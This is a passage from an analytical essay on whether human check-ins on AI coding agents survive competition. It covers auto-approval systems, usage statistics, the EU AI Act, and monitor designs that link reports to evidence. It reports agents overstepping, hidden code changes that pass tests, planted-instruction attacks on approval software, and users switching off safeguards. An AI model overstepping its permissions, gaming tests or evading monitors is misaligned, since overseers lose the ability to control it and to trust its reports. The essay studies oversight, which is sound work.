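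They also prove that no way of scoring each agent on its own situation alone can always identify which question the person should answer first, because that depends on which other agents are waiting. In simulations, a policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had 18% to 31% lower costs on average than three standard rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that every answer is correct, so it has no equivalent of d and doesn't allow for the person's answers getting worse over the day.

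Neither model covers irreversible mistakes. The number of irreversible actions doesn't affect the test for each one, but it still matters because small risks add up over a long job. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that in general the agent must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor decides in a way that the agent can learn, the agent can ask less and less often over time and still do almost as well as the mentor.

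In a later version, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. That would spare the engineer most of her 400 prompts. Whether it would protect the customers depends on how the agent measures closeness. If it compares only surnames and telephone numbers, the father and son look just like the real duplicates she has already told it to merge, so it could merge their records without asking.

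## Whether check-ins survive competition

Even if a company knew exactly when to check its agents, it would have to keep checking them after its competitors stopped. A rival that lets its agent move the billing records overnight without stopping for a check-in gets its new system sooner and frees an engineer for other work. Many people who doubt that AI can stay a tool expect this pressure to be decisive.

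### The erosion argument

Their argument has four premises.

1. Check-ins cost time.
2. Companies that drop them gain an advantage over companies that keep them.
3. Some of the harm that check-ins would have prevented falls on other people.
4. Nothing binds all the rivals to keep them.

If all four premises are true, companies will drop check-ins that society would be better off keeping, even if nobody is reckless. Without premise 3, companies would still drop some check-ins, but only those that cost more than the harm they prevent.

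Let V be the harm a check prevents on average, c its cost, and s the share of the harm that the company itself would bear. The check is worth making if V > c, but the company gains from making it only if

sV > c

For example, a review that costs $10 before an agent erases some backups prevents $200 of harm on average if the reviewer catches a fifth of mistakes. A company that would bear only 2% of the harm saves $4 from the review, so it drops it. The company would have to bear more than 5% of the harm for the review to be worth keeping. A perfect reviewer would prevent $1,000 of harm, which would leave even the company with the 2% share $10 better off. Companies under competition will therefore drop the least effective checks first.

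The billing company would bear most of the cost of losing its own accounts, so it has good reason to check before erasing the backups. A 2% share of the cost is more plausible for a hosting firm that erases a client's only copy of its data and whose contract limits compensation to a month's fees.

### Gwern's two arguments

The writer Gwern made the best-known case that tools will lose to agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. For example, if a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast.

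With a two-minute wait at every prompt, the billing job takes just over 21 hours instead of eight, so removing the prompts makes it 2.7 times as fast. With a newer model that needs only four hours without the waits, removing the prompts makes the job 4.3 times as fast, even though the engineer is no slower than before.

Gwern also thinks that people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare the openings. This is a good reason to remove people, but it isn't an example of erosion, because a chess player bears all the consequences of losing. The US military's drones are closer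 to an example. Gwern writes that the Air Force has struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee them, and that operational pressure is leading the pilots it has to approve decisions without real scrutiny. He accepts that laws or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

Gwern also argues that systems that act learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. A trial that adapts as results arrive, for instance, can often stop after a fraction of the observations a fixed trial would need. He adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

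This is a serious objection to a tool that may only produce output from a fixed set of data. The billing agent discovers that 212 customers are missing because it can run a count, and it can then look for them. But hardly any of the actions Gwern lists here would need a person's approval. An agent could choose which records to read and which scripts to test on copies, and still wait for approval before erasing the old database. The proof also compares only how well the two systems do the task, so it doesn't account for harm to anyone else.

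Permission prompts are harder to use with an agent that learns by running real experiments. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes agents at the self-driving company Nuro that study failures in an evaluation, propose a change, test it and start again. One engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. If it had needed his approval for each experiment, it would have waited all night to run the first one.

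### Users switched off prompts first

Coding agents are the best place to test the premises, because millions of people use them and their makers record what happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed use of Claude Code when users had to approve each action by default. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

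Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in, but The Decoder reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise is also less reassuring because preventing a dangerous action wasn't among the common reasons for interrupting. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who stay with a product for 750 sessions may also have been keener on autonomy from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changes people's behavior.

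The median turn still lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, before falling back a little. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That gap counts against a strong version of the erosion argument, in which competition forces everyone to use all the autonomy available. Later in 2026, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis, put the longest 0.1% above an hour and found little supervision in more than 80% of long turns.

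Many users also loosened the permission rules themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

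OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always permitted a command that starts another copy of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with its safeguards off.

These people clicked "don't ask again" because they wanted fewer interruptions, not because a rival company forced them to. A developer who writes a broad rule saves her own time, while her employer bears most of the risk. Premise 3 therefore applies within a company as well as between companies.

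Habit seems to matter as well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If developers were weighing the risk of each job, or if competition dictated their choices, the kind of work would probably matter more. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others did. They may have used agents more, but knowing about the risks evidently hadn't made them careful.

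### The companies change the defaults

On 23 April, OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review for Codex, which lets a second AI agent answer requests that would otherwise go to the user. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet, and it needs approval only to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use.

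| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without a request | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests. With Auto-review, she answers three.

Anthropic had begun testing a similar system, auto mode, in March. In August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users had already chosen another default. It also stopped charging subscribers on those plans for the extra computing that the automated check uses. It planned to make auto mode the default for large organisations too within about a month. A person still takes over reviewing if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

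On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending the default beyond programming. The safety results it had published, however, were specifically for Claude Code. In February, the company had pointed out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and that the move away from approving each action might be slower in fields where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work.

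OpenAI's defaults changed less. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), a practitioner's guide from May, reports that Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a later post on the same blog, reports that by the end of August OpenAI had removed the "full-auto" option, and the sandbox now blocked any file request if it couldn't determine whether its rules allowed access. Codex still couldn't change files outside the working folders by default, and it still had no internet access. Both companies tightened their automated limits over the summer, so they were not simply racing to remove safeguards.

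The companies do compete openly on how safe those limits are. Anthropic's August announcement includes a test it commissioned of attempts to hijack models with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the figures came out. Even though Anthropic paid for it, the comparison gives both companies a reason to improve the software that approves actions, but neither has much reason to help people answer approval prompts more carefully once most users no longer see any.

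The software can also overrule the user in some cases. If Auto-review refuses an action and the user approves it anyway, Codex sends it back to Auto-review, which takes her approval into account. But it can refuse again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of refusal, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. In auto mode, Claude Code should never send a company's secrets outside the company, even on request. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This might well prevent some serious mistakes, but it reverses the arrangement Karnofsky had in mind, in which the machine proposed actions and a person made the final decision.

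### What a company gains

Premise 2 holds only if working with fewer check-ins gives an actual advantage. Anthropic reports that on its team and enterprise plans, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (finished sets of changes that a programmer submits for review). Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

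By a rough calculation, if cutting interruptions to a ninth raises output by 25%, prompts must have taken up a little over a fifth of the time needed to produce a pull request. That slows the work noticeably, but much less than in Gwern's trading example or in a billing job where every action needs an answer. A software company could probably survive for years with 20% less output per programmer than its rivals if customers had some other reason to prefer it, but a trading firm that always acted second could not.

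Even 25% may be too high. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after the change, and the people who adopted auto mode may already have been the most productive. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and somebody has to review the extra ones. Jellyfish Research similarly found that long-running agents produced more code, and that most of the code from long tasks came from agents with little supervision. This doesn't prove that supervision holds agents back, since people may well leave an agent alone because the work is going well.

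The advantage could be greatest for companies that develop AI, since they can use each model to build the next. Google's conclusions about this appear to conflict. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated in a section heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, thought AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

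Both could be right if AI has made some steps much faster while others still slow the whole process. By Amdahl's law, the remaining human steps at Google would then take up a larger share of the total time with every new model. The pressure to remove those steps would be strongest in the companies whose mistakes could affect the most people.

### Did the prompts go because they failed?

Anthropic gives a different reason for changing the default: manual approval wasn't protecting anyone. In its experiment, paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the software did. If a check catches almost nothing, society loses almost nothing when companies drop it, and competition only leads them to make a sensible change sooner.

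Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real projects had a similar result. A grading model found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But a difference in how often sessions get flagged could produce this gap. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions, and about six of those involve serious harm. If the same systems flag 260 of every 1,000 automated sessions, and 2.4% of those involve serious harm, that is also about six, so the two settings are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session gets flagged, so the true difference could be zero, reversed, or much larger than the reported gap.

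An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and verifies each action by hand. If many users do this, manual approval will look more dangerous than it is, because they reserve it for dangerous work. Automated approval will also look safer than it is if the model that graded the harm overlooks the same mistakes as the model that approves actions. However, automated sessions tend to run longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong and could make automated approval look more dangerous than it is.

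The comparison is therefore weak evidence that automated approval is safer, but it makes it hard to believe that approval prompts were preventing much harm for the typical user. The effect of automated approval also depends on what it replaced. A careful engineer who read every request would lose some protection if software took over, but any check would improve the quarter of sessions that began with checks off. Trębacz and colleagues gave this as a reason for Auto-review, since people who found the prompts too irritating switched to full access and lost the sandbox's protection.

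If companies dropped prompts only because they failed, they should keep checks that work, even slow ones, but under competitive pressure they might drop those too. Before auto mode came out, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, had built a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a colleague on Slack. That seems a better use of a person than hundreds of identical prompts, because each request would be unusual enough to read. Zhou dropped the system once auto mode was available. Nobody measured how well it worked, but dropping it is what we would expect if convenience mattered at least as much as effectiveness.

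The two explanations also support each other. A company keeps a check only if sV > c, and a reviewer who has stopped reading lowers V, so competition removes failing prompts first. Competition also helps explain why companies replaced the prompts instead of repairing them. They could have cut 400 prompts to five and given people the time and information to judge each one, but they would still have had to wait for a person.

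### Where people remain

People are still involved in agents' work. In February, Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude made these judgements. When staff checked them, Claude was nearly always right when it had judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on the involvement Anthropic could observe, though people may have reviewed some of the work later without leaving a trace in its data. The figure also predates the changes to the defaults.

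For longer tasks, the breakdown by complexity matters more than the average. People were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, and partly because experienced users take on harder work. Only about 0.8% of all the actions seemed irreversible, which is close to the five in 400 in the billing job. A company could therefore check every irreversible action and still leave the agent alone nearly all the time.

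The Gemini 4 Argon report found that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is the best evidence that competition hasn't already removed people from the process, since an AI lab has more reason than most companies to remove them. But somebody who tells an agent what to build, or fixes the part it couldn't do, contributes to a change without necessarily checking it. Google needs these people because its agents can't yet do everything, and competition gives it a reason to keep them only until the agents can. It has no such reason to keep someone who only catches mistakes, because the work would get finished without her.

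Companies still have people check certain things by hand. Zhou reads each of Claude's reviews of his colleagues' code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A bad review or message would harm someone else, but it would also immediately embarrass the person who sent it. That embarrassment raises s, the share of the harm the sender bears, without any rule or contract. Wu and colleagues mention a survey of 448 Microsoft developers that fits this pattern. The developers accepted less AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome.

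Review of finished code is the most common check-in that remains. At Adobe, agents running in auto mode build and verify web pages, and engineers review the resulting pull requests. Nuro's overnight agent had three pull requests ready by morning. This final check matters more the longer agents work without stopping, and any increase in their output adds to the review queue.

The erosion argument applies to this review too, and some programmers are ready to give it up. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can, and that mandatory human review is hard to defend except for high-stakes changes, such as long-lasting design decisions and security-critical parts of regulated systems. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, cites earlier work in which most of the AI-generated pull requests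 examined had received no human review. At the start-up, agents acted through people's accounts, so its approval records were weaker evidence that a person had approved anything.

Careful review at the end is also a poor substitute for checks along the way. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a reviewer who reads every line can miss it. The developers were describing their own habits, and they probably made themselves sound more careful than they were.

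### What competition explains

Human decisions have moved towards the beginning and end of the work. *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* (Miller, 2026) covers Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about carrying out the work. People also set the sandbox and the list of forbidden actions before the agent starts. Each of these choices takes a few minutes and affects hundreds of actions, so even a company under heavy pressure has time to make them.

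By default, Claude Code no longer asks a person to approve each routine action, and it is unlikely to do so again. Competition explains only part of this change. Users clicked "don't ask again" and testers approved dangerous commands for other reasons. Competition better explains why the defaults changed so quickly once automated approval was available, why Anthropic extended its own automated approval to other apps before publishing comparable safety results for them, and why nobody seems to have put much effort into better approval prompts.

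Premise 4 is only partly true of programming, because employers can set rules for their own staff. Zhou built his system because Nuro's security and legal departments wouldn't let engineers skip permissions altogether. But a security department protects its own company. In the billing job, it would probably require a person's approval before the agent erased the backups, since the company could lose everything. It would have much less reason to require approval before the agent deleted 60 supposed duplicates. Checking them properly would take the engineer half an hour, and if six were real customers, those customers would bear most of the harm and the company might not hear about it for a month. Check-ins like this are the ones competition is most likely to remove, even if they work.

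## Rules and designs that could keep people deciding

A law could force every company to keep a check-in that competition would otherwise remove. But it is much easier to require that a person be present than to require that they affect the outcome. If the law says that someone must approve the deletion of 60 supposed duplicates, an inspector can confirm from the log that the engineer did so. Her approval has an effect only if she would have refused a batch that included six real customers, which the inspector can't confirm from the log.

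### What Article 14 requires

The best-known duty of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people who do this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
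- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The safe-halt requirement would be hard for the billing agent to meet, since stopping it halfway through the switch-over would leave customers split between two systems. Making people aware of over-reliance is much easier. A warning in the manual might meet that requirement, although instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias.

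Article 14 sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each caught half of the false matches and judged independently, together they would catch three-quarters. But the EU or a member state can waive this rule by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate.

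The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the kinds of system that count as high-risk, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, and AI safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. An agent that moves billing records almost certainly falls outside the list, even if it deletes real customers' records.

None of this applies yet. The duty was to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

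One reason for the delay is that nobody has finished the technical standards that would define "effectively" in practice for providers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act itself too demanding and argues that the Omnibus only provided more time.

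### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks duties like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

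His first complaint is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk-scoring software, but often to detain defendants it recommended releasing. Under some guidance, a decision counts as fully automated if reviewers agree with the software too often, a test that an engineer could satisfy by refusing harmless requests at random.

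Green also argues that the duty makes bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing because judges still had discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than discretion.

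The person in the loop may also take the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the billing job, an engineer's approval might make it acceptable to let an agent delete customers, and then make her the obvious person to blame.

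Green proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and its oversight in writing, with evidence that the oversight works, and submit this for public review before using the system. This is a good standard for companies too. But much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which no reviewer can look up. The engineer can phone a supposed duplicate and ask. His evidence is therefore less reason to be pessimistic about checks on facts, provided she has time to call.

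### Does the duty at least make someone responsible?

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that these duties have purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles for the person, including protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down and providing accountability. For example, a customer who loses her account can complain to a named person, even if that person could not have spotted the mistake.

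That has some value, but it matters who bears the responsibility. In the earlier example, a company bearing 2% of the harm would drop a $10 review that prevents $200 of harm on average. If the law raised the company's share to 10%, the review would save it $20, giving it a reason to keep the review. Naming the engineer as responsible does not raise the company's share, and may lower it if the company can blame her when a customer sues.

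*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to how much each human-in-the-loop arrangement lets the person do, because many failures are outside that person's control. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that American policymakers are making human review the default safeguard because they assume it preserves accountability.

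Article 14 does fairly well here because its main duty falls on the provider that designs the system. Crootof and colleagues similarly recommend regulating the whole system of person and machine instead of just adding a person to it. Whether Article 14 does this in practice will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch mistakes or accept a manual and a stop button as sufficient.

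### Why airlines still have two pilots

Some industries have kept people in place despite strong reasons to remove them. Autopilots do much of the flying on an airliner, and a second pilot is expensive. But American and European rules require two pilots, so no airline can undercut another by flying with one.

Manufacturers and airlines have looked into leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, a study for the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, concluded that with current cockpit designs nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The burden of proof was on those who wanted fewer people, the reverse of the position in software. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September the agency was also moving towards requirements for AI systems in aviation, a separate matter from crew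 size.

Regulators did make an exception for some smaller jets. For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that otherwise needed two. It withdrew this permission in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the permission's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Industry groups questioned the decision and asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Until it does, outsiders can't judge how dangerous the flights were, but the episode suggests that conditions on an exemption are harder to enforce than a rule requiring two pilots.

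People with a stake in the two-pilot rule also defend it. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes a campaign by transport unions that includes cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. Permission prompts have no such supporters, since the people who answer them often click "don't ask again". The two-pilot rule also costs each customer little. If a second pilot cost $300 an hour, the cost split among 150 passengers would be $2 each per hour.

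### Cars that check whether the driver is watching

A driver supervising a partly automated car is more like the billing engineer, because the machine does most of the work and her mind can wander. A United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems, in force since 2024, applies in the EU and many other countries. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn her if she isn't. If she keeps ignoring the warnings, the car must stop itself.

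The United States has relied more on recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the safety regulator considered Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention inadequate. The following April, after further crashes, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had solved the problem.

These rules come closer to requiring an effect, because they test whether the driver is paying attention, not just whether she is in the seat. A camera can detect that her eyes are on the road, but not that she has understood what she sees. The duty also lasts only as long as the car needs a driver. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities with the authorities' permission, so regulation has not kept a driver in every car.

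| | Two pilots | Driver monitoring | Approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every airline | Every carmaker selling such systems where the rule applies | In the EU, companies with high-risk AI from December 2027, but probably not the billing company |
| What an inspector can see | Whether two pilots are on duty | Whether the car reacts when a test driver looks away | Who pressed "approve" |
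| Who pays for a failure | Mainly the airline | Often the driver, though the carmaker may face a recall | Depends on contracts and national law |

AI work therefore lacks most of what kept these rules in force. Legislators could fix part of this by widening the list of high-risk uses and making companies liable for what their agents delete. Making lapses visible would be harder, because a pilot's absence is obvious, while an inspector could detect an engineer's inattention only by testing her.

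### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Testing would matter even more if the work of approving gradually made people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does, and that current agents speed up the decline.

Their argument begins with why agents need an overseer. Agents are useful because they can handle tasks whose steps nobody has listed, so nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. Somebody has to judge the actions as they happen, and in practice this is the user, who is also trying to get her own work done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Meanwhile, she gets less practice at the work and becomes less able to recognise a mistake or take over.

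Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what they do. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may lead agents to write more of them, which would make the next overseer's job even harder.

The evidence for the earlier steps is better than the evidence for the loop. People miss more as approvals accumulate, but the evidence on lost skill is mixed, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising an agent.

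Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. But a search engine, they reply, returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan she must keep in mind. Adaptation could also make things worse if people learn that they can stop reading. Another objection is that better-aligned agents won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences can't produce them if those users have stopped looking carefully.

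They only partly agree with a third objection, that better tools would help, because an explanation can lead people to stop thinking. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. So each design below needs to give the engineer more than a better-written case for approval.

### Approval for only a few actions

The simplest change is for the harness to run reversible actions automatically and hold the others for a person to approve. Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities concluded that approving each action becomes impossible as chains of actions get longer. Approving 4,000 actions at 15 seconds each would take a person nearly 17 hours.

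Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a held action should come with alternatives. The engineer might see a choice between deleting 60 records, keeping them, and calling a sample of the customers, instead of just "Delete these 60 records?" This makes it harder to approve by reflex, and may remind her that she can call the customers.

The main argument for this design is that irreversible mistakes can do enough harm to justify a check even by a reviewer who misses most errors. Reviewers are also likely to pay more attention to requests when they are rare, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers can't confirm that, because it put the dangerous command among many routine ones. The design's main weakness is that each of the five requests depends on dozens of earlier actions the engineer hasn't seen.

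She could partly protect herself by writing down what should count as a duplicate before she sees the agent's answer. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they use an algorithm's advice. But in the trial with professional analysts, those who had stated a preference still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A written answer would at least leave a record that she had switched, and a manager could ask why.

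### Approval of a plan

A plan lets the engineer influence hundreds of actions in a few minutes, so it is the check-in a hurried company is most likely to keep. The danger is that she will assume the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its behaviour and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

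A company can narrow this gap by having the harness enforce parts of the plan. "Clean up the duplicates" is too vague to enforce because it permits both careful and careless deletion. Ordinary software can check a more specific condition, such as "Stop if the new total differs from the old one by more than ten customers." With that condition in the plan, the agent would have had to stop when it found 212 customers missing, however it interpreted the discrepancy.

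Conditions like this work only for problems that someone foresaw. The engineer can easily predict that totals might differ. She is less likely to think of a father and son who share a telephone number, and if the agent had already counted them as one customer, the totals would not reveal the mistake.

### Stops the agent starts itself

An agent that asks for help could cover some of what the plan leaves out. It already has the relevant details, and the engineer doesn't need to watch it work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Anthropic's approach to user control emphasises instructions at the start and agents that ask for the user's input when they need it.

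The evidence that consulting the user helps is modest. Agents that asked questions overstepped less often than others, but when they did overstep, their first question usually came too late to prevent it. An agent can ask only about choices it recognises. If it has already assumed that a surname and telephone number prove identity, it may not ask whether they do.

Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that current systems determine what people see of their work, and that a person in the loop is a solution only if she can inspect that work independently. Better questions from the agent wouldn't meet that objection, because she also needs a way to find the decisions it didn't ask about.

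### Reports tied to evidence

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) have tried to build one. A second AI, the monitor, reviews the agent's work and lists decisions the user should verify, with links to the evidence for each. The engineer would read "The agent treated customers with the same surname and telephone number as one person" and could open the action where this happened.

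Long logs make that difficult, so ordinary software first organises them. It splits the record into small pieces that keep their original location, groups each request with the agent's actions and response, and groups related activities. This step uses no language model, so it can't invent evidence. The monitor then reads the organised record and selects what to report.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on three sets of 100 software examples. In one set, the researchers removed requirements from the instructions, and the monitor had to identify which choices the instructions no longer settled. In another, they changed what the code did without making any existing test fail, for example by accepting similar answers where the instructions required an exact match. The last set came from real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor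 saw only the record from before the objection.

The table shows the average score across the eight models, where 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor had to do | Original record | Organised record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice requirements missing from the instructions | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Locate a hidden change in the code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Explain what the change did | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Find evidence of a decision the user later objected to | 0.51 | 0.56 |

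Organising the record helped the models find hidden changes much more than it helped them understand those changes. For the real objections, the monitor still identified none of the right evidence in more than 40% of cases.

Length made this worse. In a comparison of three models, the monitor found some of the right evidence in an average of 67% of real sessions for the shortest third of records and 42% for the longest third. Organising the longest records raised the average to 53%, so the method makes long tasks easier to oversee, but the models still did much better on short records without help.

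Sun and colleagues also added the monitor to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, the instructions listed both accuracy and recall as goals without ranking them, and Codex stopped to ask the user which mattered more. In another, validation data (examples set aside for checking a model) had leaked into training and produced an apparent improvement. Codex reported the leak and kept the older version. Without the monitor, it disclosed none of the five problems. Five selected cases can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

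None of these tests measured whether people made better decisions with the reports. That is the most important gap, because an engineer who sees a list of ten decisions could assume there were no others. But the design does address a problem that pass-or-fail checks can't. Chen and colleagues observe that a single final check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. An engineer learns little about 400 actions from seeing that the totals match, but a link to the rule for duplicates gives the engineer something specific to dispute.

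### Going back to manual work

She can dispute that rule only if she knows the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their task without AI, as Bainbridge had proposed for plant operators. They worry that individuals will lose skill and that organisations will have nobody left who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

The colonoscopy studies give some reason to try this, but their findings conflict on whether skill declines, and neither tested whether regular manual work prevents it. The engineer would also still need another way to learn what the agent had done recently.

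A company could get more from the practice by making it part of the job. Before the agent starts, the engineer might move 30 accounts by hand, including some awkward ones. She would learn how the old system stored names and dates, and form her own idea of what counts as a duplicate. Her 30 results would be an independent check on the agent's. The work might take an hour or two, and the check would miss any problem that didn't appear in her sample. If one account in 100 had a particular fault, 30 random accounts would have only a 26% chance of including one.

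### Friction, rotation and training

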